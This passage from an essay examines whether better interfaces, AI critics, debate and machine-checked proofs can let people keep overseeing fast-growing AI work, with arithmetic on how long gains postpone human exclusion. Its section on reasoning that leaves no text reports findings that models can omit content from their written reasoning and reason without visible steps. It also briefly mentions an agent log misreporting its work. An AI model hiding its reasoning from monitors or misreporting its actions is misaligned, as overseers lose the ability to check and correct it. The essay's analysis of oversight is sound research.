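It is harder to establish whether AI agents are now doing this to programmers. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers at two points in time, found that they were moving from doing the work to supervising it. They spent less of their time creating code but didn't review more of it, so they had less of the practice that used to build their understanding. A student told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and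 colleagues said he understood agent-written code only superficially, because he hadn't written it, and once spent a long time finding out how to change a font size.

These are self-reports, and the confidence ratings in the experiments show that people judge their own skill poorly. A proper test would measure how well developers work without AI, before and after a year or two of relying on it, and compare them with developers who had not relied on it. A person may also understand one piece of code superficially without having lost any general ability.

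The argument's better-supported claim is that skill matters for review. In the study of silent defects, people who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39% and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If an advanced programmer declined to the intermediate level, she would fix about a third fewer defects, and more experience delegating work would not make up for it. The study included only seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

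If practice builds understanding and AI removes the practice, overseers get worse at reviewing over time even when their tools stay the same. A faster interface can't reverse this, but another kind of practice might. The participants who learned that they had missed defects nearly doubled their success rate within a single session. Ordinary work seldom provides such feedback, because an overseer who approves a silent defect may never find out. Employers who want to preserve the skill would have to provide this feedback deliberately.

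### What better displays can fix

Some overseers fail because they aren't shown the information they need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the permission requests in commercial products and found that most show a raw command on a single line. A few ask only whether to allow "this action", so the user has to guess what it is. Even an expert may be unable to judge some of the raw commands. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 105 review failures in the reports of damaged files.

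Those failures happened because the product left out information, not because reviewers lacked concentration or expertise. A designer could add that information, for instance by showing which files would change or whether the user could undo the change.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An AI model did the analysis, and no human overseers were involved, so the result shows only that there was an opportunity to catch the errors. But a display that pointed a person to the evidence might have prevented many of those failures.

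Experiments with better displays have produced clear gains in speed. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. With an improved interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. Checking an agent's work requires finding out what it did, but the participants didn't have to decide whether the agent was right.

*HANSEL* (2026) comes closer to real oversight. Fourteen people checked an agent's answers to questions such as how much a family would save with a museum membership, and half of the answers were wrong. The ordinary interface showed the answer, links to the sources and a list of the agent's steps. The new interface also used an AI model to select the relevant pages, opened them as the agent had left them, and highlighted the relevant passages. This cut the number of pages per task from about five to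 between two and three. People who reached the correct answer took 130 seconds with the new interface and 168 with the ordinary one.

Participants corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with the new interface and 17 of 28 with the old, a difference that could easily be chance. They also worked faster with the new interface, so they corrected about 44% more errors per hour, with most of that gain coming from speed. This is the strongest experimental result in favour of better interfaces. But like the improved interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, the new interface raised people's confidence (from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7) much more than their accuracy. Some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps.

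A tidy display can hide errors. Before their main experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart, the summary that focused most on the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach had been reasonable. In an earlier trial, 12 people ran three tasks at once with the standard display, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. One of those people had believed a log that misreported what was in a shopping basket.

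*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured the workload of people reading Java code and found that an AI assistant increased it, for both short and long programs and for both novices and experts. The readers still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare it with the assistant's output. A practitioner quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) made the same complaint about AI-written work in general, saying she had to go through it line by line because she was accountable for it.

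### Dividing the failures

The channel view explains more or fewer failures depending on what counts as a channel problem. If it means too few bits per second, the view explains almost none. In the study of silent defects, none of the 43 misses clearly resulted from slow reading or typing. Anthropic's testers only had to read one command and answer yes or no, and 86% of them answered incorrectly.

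Missing or badly organised information contributed to 31 of the 105 review failures in the reports of damaged files, or about 30%. The interface experiments suggest a lower figure. Across *HANSEL* and the main experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people missed 22 of 52 wrong answers with the ordinary displays and 20 of 52 with the better ones, so the better displays eliminated about 9% of the misses.

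In 29 of the 43 missed defects, people made no checks beyond the compulsory or generic ones. A display that listed the untested requirements might have helped them see where to look, so one could attribute these misses to limited channel bandwidth, which would raise its share to two-thirds. But the interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed the requirements, and people caught no more wrong answers with it than without it.

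The current evidence suggests that better displays could help reviewers catch between a tenth and a third of the errors they now miss, while a higher bit rate would help them catch hardly any. Reviewers miss the other two-thirds or more because they don't understand the work or don't pay enough attention to it. The experiments are too small and too concentrated on programming to narrow these estimates, and they don't show how many of these remaining errors reviewers couldn't have found and how many they missed because they didn't look.

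## Whether machines can raise understanding or replace it

If reviewers miss most errors because they don't understand the work or don't attend to it, a faster channel will not help them much, but a machine that helps them understand the work might. People who take this third position agree that comprehension is the limit but don't think it is fixed. An AI could present the work in a form that people grasp sooner, or point out flaws for them to judge. In a few fields, software can check the work so thoroughly that nobody needs to understand most of it.

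### Notation and pictures

Most people can multiply 48 by 37 on paper but would struggle to multiply XLVIII by XXXVII. The two problems contain the same information, but the digits in 48 and 37 line up in columns, which lets a person split the problem into small multiplications she knows by heart. A good notation is both an interface and an aid to thought, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute over whether bandwidth or comprehension limits oversight. It helps without adding bandwidth, but it also contradicts the claim that no interface speeds up understanding.

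An AI could produce notation on request, much as Engelbart hoped computers would. It could turn the pharmacist's 2,400-word proposal into a table with a row for each pair of drugs and columns for the old and new rules, so that a dropped warning would appear as an empty cell. She would still need to know what the two drugs do together to understand what the empty cell meant.

Visualizations made by AI agents have already helped a person oversee the agents' work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of agents on three X-ray experiments. The person often spotted problems that called for scientific judgment, particularly in visualizations made by one of the agents. Mistakes the person caught in the agents' work accounted for 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, and the agents did almost all the repairs.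 Those figures include problems the person found in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the visualizations.

A picture also hides whatever its maker didn't plot. If the pharmacist's table has no column for kidney function, she could study every cell and still approve a rule that fails patients with kidney disease.

### What a summary costs

Suppose the agent attaches a 240-word summary to its proposal. The pharmacist reads it in one minute instead of ten, and because it is well organised, she needs 15 minutes of thought instead of 30. Including typing, each check takes 17.5 minutes. If she still caught 80% of the errors, she would catch 2.74 an hour instead of 1.16.

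But a summary can leave out the passage that is wrong. If it hides half of the errors, she catches only 40% of them. She still catches 1.37 errors an hour, so by this measure the hospital would see an improvement. In an eight-hour day, though, she would approve about 16 faulty proposals instead of 2.

She could protect herself by also reading the whole proposal. The check would then take 27.5 minutes, still much less than the 41.5 minutes it takes without a summary, because the summary shortened her thinking. A summary that she has to check is worth having only if it helps her think. If this one had saved her only reading time, going through both documents would take 42.5 minutes, a minute longer than having no summary.

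Comparing the proposal with the summary won't reveal something missing from both. An agent that left kidney patients out of the proposal will probably leave them out of the summary too.

Developers can instead train models to write work that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce solutions that a smaller model could evaluate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this kind of training aims for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. Readers still have to check whether an argument they can easily follow is correct.

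### Critics and debates

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed that criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for code. Critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

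In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped the judge could recognise the better argument even when it would have been unable to find the answer alone.

In encouraging early experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges had to answer questions about a passage they couldn't see, while AI debaters could quote from it. Debate worked better than "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage too. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence, which would mean the debaters were partly acting as a channel for information rather than improving the judges' understanding.

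Helping a judge through debate is harder when the judge already has the material but doesn't know how to interpret it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. In the basic experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

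| Judge and type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, one AI arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate, then a question on a related point | 51% | 58% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people pick the right statement, but a lone adviser did not. Even after a debate, individual judges were right only eight percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. Encouragingly, people who were very confident after a debate were more often right, which wasn't true of the programmers who missed silent defects.

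The question on a related point is the best evidence on whether debate raises understanding, because people who had come to understand the topic should have done better on parts of it that the debate hadn't covered. Carro and colleagues say the benefit did carry over, but their own statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise from 51% to 58% is no evidence that it did. People may have learned little more than which answer to pick.

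Both AI judges in the table were more accurate before reading anything than people were after reading. The comparison is unfair to the people, because many of them started with a false belief. Still, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar ordering when judges used a debate to assess claims about COVID-19. People got 70.1% right, and AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5%. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would be tempted to let the AI judge decide, which would remove human oversight.

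### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used only AI judges, but their results are a good guide to what a human judge would need to do. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In three of five pairings, judges accepted wrong answers less often with debate than with consultancy, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and in the other two debate made no difference.

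Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. Being better at solving the problems wasn't enough, since one of the unsuccessful pairings had a wider gap in solving ability than one of the successful ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, once a critic had spoken, judges checked far less and simply reported its opinion, which looks very like automation bias. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

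Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In programming, a good opening statement might contain an input that makes the code fail. Such an input would have let the reviewers who missed the refund error in the earlier experiment see the defect in seconds. They wouldn't have had to trust the critic, because they could have seen that the total was wrong.

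Objections are seldom so easy to settle outside programming. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI reviewers of scientific papers with human ones. The most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws, against 31% for human reviews, and at least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invalid. For another AI reviewer, at least 16.2% were invalid. The comparison shows that AI reviewers can find flaws people miss, but it doesn't show what an editor would do with the list.

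Checking a critic's objections takes time. Suppose a critic gives the pharmacist three objections and each takes four minutes to check. If she does this on top of her usual review, she spends 53.5 minutes in total. Even if she caught every error, she would catch 1.12 an hour, slightly fewer than the 1.16 she catches now. A critic can make each review more reliable, but it can't help her catch more errors per hour unless it replaces some of her own searching.

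If she only read the proposal and checked the three objections, the review would take 23.5 minutes. With a critic that found 64% of the errors, she would catch 1.63 an hour, about as many as with a perfect interface. But she would miss the 36% of errors that the critic couldn't detect, instead of 20%. A hospital that wanted 80% reliability therefore couldn't use this method alone.

### As the gap widens

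The proposer and the critic may both become far more capable than the person judging them. Engels and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 with four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one, including a search for back doors in code. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between the two systems, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

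That is compatible with the finding that a critic helps more when it is much better than the judge. A strong critic may add ten points to a judge's score, but the score can still fall if the problems become hard enough. Saunders and colleagues similarly observed that scale improves the critic but also makes the work harder to criticise.

Whether a person can keep up then depends on the form of the objections. If the critic offers a failing test, she can run it herself, even if writing it took skill she lacks. But if the critic objects that a drug will build up in patients with a rare enzyme deficiency, and the proposer replies with a plausible calculation, she needs to understand the pharmacology to know who is right. Elasky and colleagues mention a known weakness of debate called obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. Theorists have designed forms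 of debate to reduce this risk, but nobody has shown that they work with human judges on problems of this kind.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians can accept a result without following its proof. In Lean, the language that OpenAI used to check its Navier–Stokes proof, a small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) explain that people need to trust the kernel, but not the proof or whoever wrote it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a relief for mathematicians who would otherwise check and recheck their work by hand.

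The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of it on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that only a four-page note came with it, and no paper.

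If a line contains about ten words, a person reading at 240 words a minute would need nearly six years of eight-hour working days to get through the proof, with no time to think about it. The Lean community certified it the next day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how, using four criteria:

- The formal statement has to be the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
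- The code has to compile. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
- The proof has to be valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

Computers did nearly all of this work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. People still had to make sure that the statement in Lean meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

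### The twenty lines that people had to read

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* sets out everything that a person has to read, which comes to about twenty lines for the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a wider family of functions. In words, Mathlib's version of the original hypothesis is that a complex number *s* has a real part of ½ whenever it meets three conditions:

- The zeta function is zero at *s*.
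- *s* is not a negative even number, such as −2 or −4.
- *s* is different from 1.

A small mistake here could make the whole proof worthless. The zeta function is zero at every negative even number, and the Riemann hypothesis excludes those zeros. Without the second condition, the statement would be false, because −2 would be a counterexample.

The condition that *s* is not 1 is less obvious. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there, about −0.977. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built this part of the library and describe the project in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The formal statement of the hypothesis that Loeffler first announced lacked the condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem at 1. The omission did no harm because the assigned value is not zero.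 If it had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

The pharmacist could read those twenty lines in a minute or two but would have no idea whether they were right. Even a number theorist relies on other people, because the lines use terms that Mathlib defines elsewhere. Machine checking therefore reduces what people have to comprehend from 17 million lines to twenty and the definitions they depend on, but people still have to comprehend those. Experts had finished most of that work before the proof existed.

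Almost nobody understood why the hypothesis was true, but they didn't need to understand that to check it. In an earlier case, the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to slides published by Lean (2026), the team checked and even simplified the argument "without fully understanding the proof". Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating a "thick jungle".

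The effort to understand the Riemann proof began after the certification. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Sernau's group also posted an edition meant for reading, which runs to 300,000 lines. That the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one counts against the view that a person's difficulty lies in the number of bits to take in.

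Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It is meant to explain the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, but it would fail as a proof itself because it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Readers can still use it safely as a summary, since they can rely on the Lean check for whether the theorem is true and use the guide only to learn why. The pharmacist has no such guarantee for the summary she reads.

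### Goals that nobody can state exactly

The same method works for some software. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, an AI translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits the method because its purpose is easy to state. Unpacking a compressed file has to give back the original. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes similar work on cryptographic code. AI systems wrote the proofs, but what they had to prove came from libraries of formal definitions that specialists maintain.

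Most work has no such library. The pharmacist wants the new rule to warn staff about dangerous combinations without annoying them so much that they ignore it. An AI could prove that the rule gives a warning for every pair of drugs on a list. The proof would still be valid if the list were missing a dangerous pair, or if the rule gave a warning for every prescription, in which case staff would soon learn to dismiss every warning.

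She could try to write a better specification, but she would have to define how dangerous a combination must be, for which patients and at what doses, and how many false alarms a tired nurse will tolerate. Much of the 30 minutes she now spends on thinking would go into that definition, and some of it depends on facts about the wards that no proof can supply. A proof of the narrow property would still save her from checking the list pair by pair, so formal methods can take over part of her job, though not the judgment.

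An AI can also write the specification. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that analyses a program, chooses properties the program should have and proves them, with almost no human labour. On three real programs it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Finding those bugs is a clear benefit whoever wrote the specification. But a theorem reassures an overseer only if it states a property she wants the program to have. To check that, she would have to read the theorems, and reading 1,200 of them at two minutes each would take 40 hours. Short specifications are also easy to misjudge, as shown by the programmers who accepted about half of the wrong assertions they were shown.

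### Reasoning that leaves no text

Overseers of AI agents have also gained understanding from the reasoning that models write down as they work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gave a reason to expect this source to last. A model of the usual design can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces its next token, so for a longer train of thought it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On a hard enough task, some of the reasoning should therefore end up as text that a person or another AI can inspect.

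In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

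AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as one of several properties that make oversight possible but are now weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. This can happen without any intent to hide reasoning. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without visible steps when their basic training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Developers pursue both because they make models more capable.

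The finding is a problem for the channel view and for anyone who hopes to raise comprehension with better explanations. If the hospital's agent writes that it dropped a warning because staff had dismissed it 200 times, the pharmacist can look up those cases and decide whether the staff were right. If the agent writes nothing, she sees only that the warning is gone, and a faster display or implant can't show her the reason because it doesn't exist as text.

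An overseer can ask the agent to explain a decision, but the explanation would be newly written and might not describe how the agent made the decision. AI critics also lack that information. Researchers could look at the model's internal activity instead, but it consists of numbers that a person can't read. Another machine would have to translate them, and the overseer would need a way to check the translation.

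Machine-checked proofs are unaffected, because the kernel checks only the proof, not how it was found. In other work, the loss so far affects short, hard steps more than long projects. A 40-minute problem is short compared with the jobs that agents now do over hours or days. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but its researchers see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

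## How long a faster interface postpones exclusion

A better interface raises an overseer's review capacity once, while the AI systems she oversees keep producing more. If the work that needs review keeps doubling, it will eventually exceed any fixed capacity. After that, people can check everything only by making the AI wait. If they instead approve work they haven't had time to check, the result is exclusion. A one-time gain in human speed can therefore postpone exclusion but not prevent it. The length of the delay depends mostly on whether the channel or comprehension is the bottleneck.

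### One gain against repeated doublings

Suppose the work doubles every d months, and a new interface multiplies review capacity by k. The work then has to double another log2(k) times before it catches up, where log2(k) is the number of doublings that make up k (one for a factor of 2, three for a factor of 8). Each doubling takes d months, so overload comes later by

postponement = d × log2(k)

The table uses doubling times of 4 and 7 months, which are close to recent measurements of AI progress. The largest gain, a factor of 100,000, is the increase from 10 bits per second to the one megabit per second that Musk forecast.

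| Gain in review capacity (k) | Postponement if d = 4 months | Postponement if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1,000 | 40 months | 70 months |
| 100,000 | 66 months | 116 months |

Each further tenfold gain adds the same 13 or 23 months, however hard it was to achieve, but a 100,000-fold gain would still postpone exclusion by between five and a half and nearly ten years. If the channel were the only limit, that would be a strong reason to build Musk's implant.

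These figures assume that the overseer gets the interface today. If engineers took five years to develop it, growth in the meantime would use up 60 of those months, leaving 6 at the faster growth rate and 56 at the slower one.

They also assume that she isn't already behind. The pharmacist in the earlier example receives a hundred proposals a day and can properly check eleven. If the number of proposals has been doubling every four months, it exceeded her capacity about a year ago, and a tenfold increase in that capacity would let her keep up for less than a month.

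A 100,000-fold gain may also be impossible to engineer. If Zheng and Meister are right that people think at about 10 bits per second, a faster interface could speed up an average typist, who sends about 4 bits per second, by a factor of 2.5 at most. That would postpone her exclusion by 5 months at d = 4 and 9 months at d = 7, even if sending information were her whole job.

### When part of the time is thinking

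An interface speeds up only the part of a review that is channel time. If that part is a share f of the total and the interface makes it s times as fast, the whole review becomes

k = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. As s grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so k can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share.

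Reading and typing take 28% of the pharmacist's 41.5-minute check, so a faster interface can speed it up by at most the factor of 1.38 calculated earlier. A perfect interface would therefore postpone overload by 1.9 months if the work doubles every four months, or by 3.3 months if it doubles every seven. In the four-month case, an interface ten times as fast as her present one would postpone overload by 1.7 months, so replacing a good headset with a megabit implant would add less than a week.

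The ceiling changes a great deal with the share of her work that counts as channel time.

| What counts as channel time | Share of the check | Highest possible gain | Postponement, d = 4 | Postponement, d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing only | 4% | 1.04 | 0.2 months | 0.4 months |
| Reading and typing | 28% | 1.38 | 1.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Reading, typing and half of the checking | 64% | 2.8 | 5.9 months | 10.3 months |
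| Reading, typing and 85% of the checking | 89% | 9.2 | 12.8 months | 22.4 months |

The bottom row applies Licklider's figure for time spent on preparation. Of the cases based on any measurement, this one most favors the channel view, and it postpones exclusion by between one and two years. To come close to the 66 months in the first table, the check would have to involve almost no thinking. With an interface 100,000 times as fast, a fortieth of a second of thought in the 41.5-minute check would halve the overall speedup.

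The interface experiments give a more realistic figure. People using *HANSEL*'s improved display corrected about 44% more errors per hour, the largest gain in the studies described earlier. If that gain held for all review work, it would postpone exclusion by 2.1 months at d = 4 and 3.7 months at d = 7. Doubling the reviewing staff would postpone it by a full doubling time of four or seven months, provided the organisation could find people with the same expertise.

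### How fast AI is growing

Nobody seems to have measured how fast the volume of AI work needing review is growing, so any value of d has to be estimated from a related quantity.

The best-known candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and estimates each agent's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

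A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs or how much it produces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An overseer checking all thousand answers would have a thousand times as much work as for one, but the horizon would be the same. Conversely, a model that can finish a week-long project may produce one long report where the overseer used to get dozens of short ones.

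The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR measured how long people take for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about human times, including for tasks that nobody completed. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The postponement formula uses only the doubling time, so this uncertainty should have little effect on it. METR may have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, however, which could still bias the doubling time.

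Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's horizon for the original GPT-4 is under 4 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 came from that easy stretch, and later doublings might have taken longer.

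It is also becoming difficult to check. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

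Anthropic's figures on its own staff are closer to what an overseer experiences. The company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, which implies a doubling about every 4.6 months. An engineer who still read every line would have over 45 times as much to read. But some code needs far less review than the rest, AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and figures from one AI company are a poor guide to other workplaces, such as hospitals.

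Anthropic also estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The share doubled more than four times in six months, but it can't double twice more because that would exceed 100%. Its growth shows how quickly people are handing over the direction of research, but doesn't measure how much work there is to check.

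*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a different skill, choosing experiments. In each of eight AI research problems, the model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The study compared the model with the best attempt by a human expert, using 24 experts in all. A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing time got a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37.

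That multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing time they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The same models on the same tasks give two values of d that differ by a factor of almost five. Neither value measures how much an overseer has to check. Better taste in choosing experiments could even reduce her work, because a researcher who picks the right experiment sooner runs fewer.

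The next table shows how long the pharmacist's 1.38-fold gain would last if the work she has to review grew at the same rate as each trend.

| What was measured | Doubling time | Postponement from a perfect interface |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, 2019–2025 | 6.5 months | 3.0 months |
| Task length since 2023 | 4.3 months | 2.0 months |
| Task length since 2024 | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 4.6 months | 2.2 months |
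| Efficiency in choosing experiments since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 1.4 months |
| Quality of final research results | 14.6 months | 6.8 months |

Under the slowest trend, a faster interface would postpone her exclusion by less than seven months. Uncertainty about d therefore matters less than uncertainty about the bottleneck, which can change the postponement from days to years.

The length of tasks that AI can complete in real work may be growing more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the postponement, since a horizon that is always 33 times too long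 still doubles at the right rate. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. That period is too short to establish a new doubling time. If the doubling time were 12 months, a perfect interface would postpone the pharmacist's exclusion by 5.6 months.

There is also evidence that Anthropic's benchmark progress has accelerated. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably drove much of the speed-up but found no decisive evidence that it did. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

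If growth keeps accelerating, the first table overstates the delay, especially for large gains. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A 100,000-fold gain would then postpone exclusion by 33 months instead of 66. No gain could postpone it by more than 40 months, because all the doublings together would take only that long.

### The pressure to remove people

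Human oversight may end because waiting for reviewers becomes too expensive, rather than because they are overloaded. An organisation could drop its reviewers for this reason even if it had enough of them.

Suppose a company's process takes 100 hours, of which people spend 5 on approvals. If AI makes everything else 100 times faster, the other 95 hours shrink to just under one. The whole process then takes about 6 hours, which is only about 17 times faster. Making the AI ten times faster again raises the speedup to about 19.6, and it can't exceed 20 while approvals still take 5 hours.

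The speed-up gives the company more reason to remove the approvals. Before it, removing them would save 5% of the time, which few managers would think worth the risk. Afterward, removing them would save 84%, even though the reviewers work as fast as before. A competitor without approvals could then finish six jobs in the time this company takes for one.

A better interface only slightly weakens the incentive to drop human approvals. If it made the approvals 1.38 times as fast, the process would run 22 times as fast as it did originally, instead of 17, but dropping the approvals would still save 79% of the remaining time. Musk's argument that a faster channel could make human oversight fast enough to keep works only if nearly all of the 5 hours of approval time is spent passing information through the channel.

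Anthropic has described the same kind of limit on AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises its view that even an AI able to improve itself couldn't learn in advance what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. Bottlenecks like these would set the pace for most people. However, a manager can abolish an approval in an afternoon, which isn't possible with the wait for a drug's long-term effects.

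The pressure could become strong in one future Anthropic describes, where people still set the direction of research but a company of 100 does the work of an organisation of 100,000. Each employee would answer for as much output as 1,000 people produce now. An employee who spent an entire eight-hour day on review would have about 29 seconds for each person-day of work.

### If review keeps improving too

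The formula treats the human side as fixed after one gain, but interfaces also improve. If review capacity doubles every D months while the work doubles every d, the work gains on the reviewers by a factor of two every

1 / (1/d − 1/D)

months. That figure replaces d in the postponement formula. If D is much longer than d, it makes little difference, and if D is as short as d, the work never catches up.

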